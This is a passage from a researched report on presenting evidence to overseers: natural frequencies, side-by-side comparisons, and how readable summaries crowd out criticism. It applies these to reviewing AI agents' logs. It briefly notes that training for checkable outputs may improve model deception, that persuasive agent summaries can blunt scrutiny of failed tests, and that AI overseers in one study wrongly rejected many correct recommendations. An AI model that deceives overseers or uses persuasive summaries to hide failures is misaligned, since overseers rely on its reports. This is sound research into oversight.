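*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives the standard example. Suppose 1% of women at a routine screening have breast cancer. Of those who have it, 80% test positive, and so do about 9.6% of those who don't. Few people can tell from these percentages how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer. The same information can be given as counts. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test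 positive, or about 7.8%, have cancer.

The same conversion works for the quiz program. Suppose a line like the one on page 31 appears in the logs of 40% of flawed programs and 2% of sound ones, which gives the likelihood ratio of 20 used earlier. Of 1,000 programs, 100 are flawed. Fifty of those pass the tests, and 20 of the 50 have such a line. The other 900 are sound and all pass the tests, and 18 of them have such a line. The engineer's program is therefore one of 38 that pass and have such a line. Of those 38, 20 are flawed, so the probability of a flaw is 53%.

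McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined the results of twenty years of research on this format. The average share of people who got the right answer was 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, as Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) report in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. Results vary a good deal between groups:

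| Participants | Correct with probabilities or percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Average across studies | 4% | 24% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |

The figures for medical students come from *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. Natural frequencies also helped the students with problems that involved two or three pieces of evidence, which are closer to what an overseer faces. The figures for managers come from *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*.

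Most people still fail when given counts. Weber and colleagues found that many turned the counts back into probabilities and then could not work through the calculation. Pictures may help some people. *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* (2025), a user study of diagrams that link uncertain facts, found that words and pictures together worked better than words alone for some questions and better than pictures alone for others.

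Natural frequencies are the best-tested way to correct the weight people give to known evidence, and they can help whether that weight is too high or too low. But someone has to supply the rates. A hospital may know how often its test gives a false alarm, while a software team rarely knows how often a particular line appears in the logs of sound programs. If the team guesses, its counts will look as clear and authoritative as counts based on measured rates.

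### Putting options side by side

Some numbers mean little until people have something to compare them with. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed this by asking people to value two music dictionaries that differed in their number of entries and the condition of their covers. A torn cover is obviously a defect, but most people do not know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with 20,000. The number of entries therefore had more influence when people saw the dictionaries together, and their preference could reverse. Margin Notes, a website that summarises the idea, attributes this to differences in how easily people can evaluate each feature on its own.

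A log has many features of this kind. An engineer who reads that an agent made 14 attempts at a task may not know whether that is normal, but the number looks like a warning sign when shown next to three other runs that needed two attempts each. The agent's previous log would also be a useful comparison, as Baxter's previous report would have been for investors.

Seeing options side by side doesn't ensure that people use the right feature, however. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, people choosing between hotels saw both options, yet the feature shown as a number still had more influence. If one program passes 98% of its tests and another 96%, putting them side by side might draw even more attention to a trivial difference. A fairer design would present the qualities that matter in the same format and, ideally, show what each difference means for users.

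### When clear writing crowds out other evidence

Making one source easier to read can reduce the influence of others. In a 2017 study, Scott Asay, Brooke Elliott and Kristina Rennekamp asked 203 people to act as investors and value a sporting goods company. Everyone read a press release with the same mixed results, but half got a version with short sentences, active verbs and descriptive headings. Participants could also read three outside opinions, which were either all positive or all negative. The table shows their valuations of the company on a scale from 1 to 11.

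| Press release | Positive outside opinions | Negative outside opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 6.90 | 6.80 |
| Hard to read | 6.91 | 6.10 |

The outside opinions moved the average valuation by 0.81 points among readers of the harder press release but by only 0.10 among readers of the easier one, who came close to ignoring independent criticism. Some of this difference could be sensible, because someone who understands the company's own account better has less need of other people's. But the company had an interest in a high valuation, and both versions gave the same facts.

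This is a reason to be cautious about clear summaries written by an AI agent. Even an accurate one may make a reader less receptive to a failed test or a colleague's doubts. One precaution would be to put the independent evidence beside the summary and make it equally readable.

AI overseers can react to a detailed account in the opposite way. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements. The evidence that would reveal a mistake was always visible, and the models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average. But they also rejected many correct ones. When the evidence didn't identify which restaurant each review described, the models rejected 39% of correct recommendations when they saw no account of how the assistant had reached them, and 60% when they saw a detailed one.

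The models had started to apply a stricter standard of proof before accepting any recommendation, but they were no worse at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues calculated that the detailed account was worth having only if a missed error did about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. The effect varied greatly between models. One rejected 96% of the correct recommendations when given the most elaborate account, while two models from Anthropic changed much less.

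Labelling each review with the restaurant's name cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two thirds. Without labels, about 60% of the wrongful rejections included the complaint that the model couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about, and this complaint disappeared with labels. Labels would probably save people effort too, but the experiment included no human overseers. Its main result also can't be used to predict how people would react, because many of the people who misjudged Magentic-UI's work became too trusting when its process looked thorough, whereas the AI overseers became too suspicious.

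### Practices and the strength of their evidence

| Practice | Strength of evidence | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Give known rates as counts instead of percentages | Strong for calculations | Many experiments, but most people still get the answer wrong |
| Show evidence in a form that makes an error visible at a glance | Moderate | Large effects in hard mazes, where every wrong route visibly crossed a wall |
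| Make people think before they see the AI system's answer or explanation | Moderate for reducing overreliance | People disliked it and accepted fewer correct answers, and long trials are rare |
| Train models to write solutions that are easy to check | Limited | Contractors judged school mathematics faster and better, but the same training may improve deception |
| List requirements and assumptions, with links to the trace | Weak | Twelve people caught no more errors, and their confidence in missed errors rose |
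| Put comparable outputs or successive logs side by side | Weak for oversight | The evidence comes from consumer choices |
| Label each piece of evidence with what it describes | Weak for people | It helped AI overseers, but the trial had no human ones |
| Add a summary of the model's reasoning to improve accuracy | Moderate evidence against | It raised trust but not scores in a trial with 559 people |
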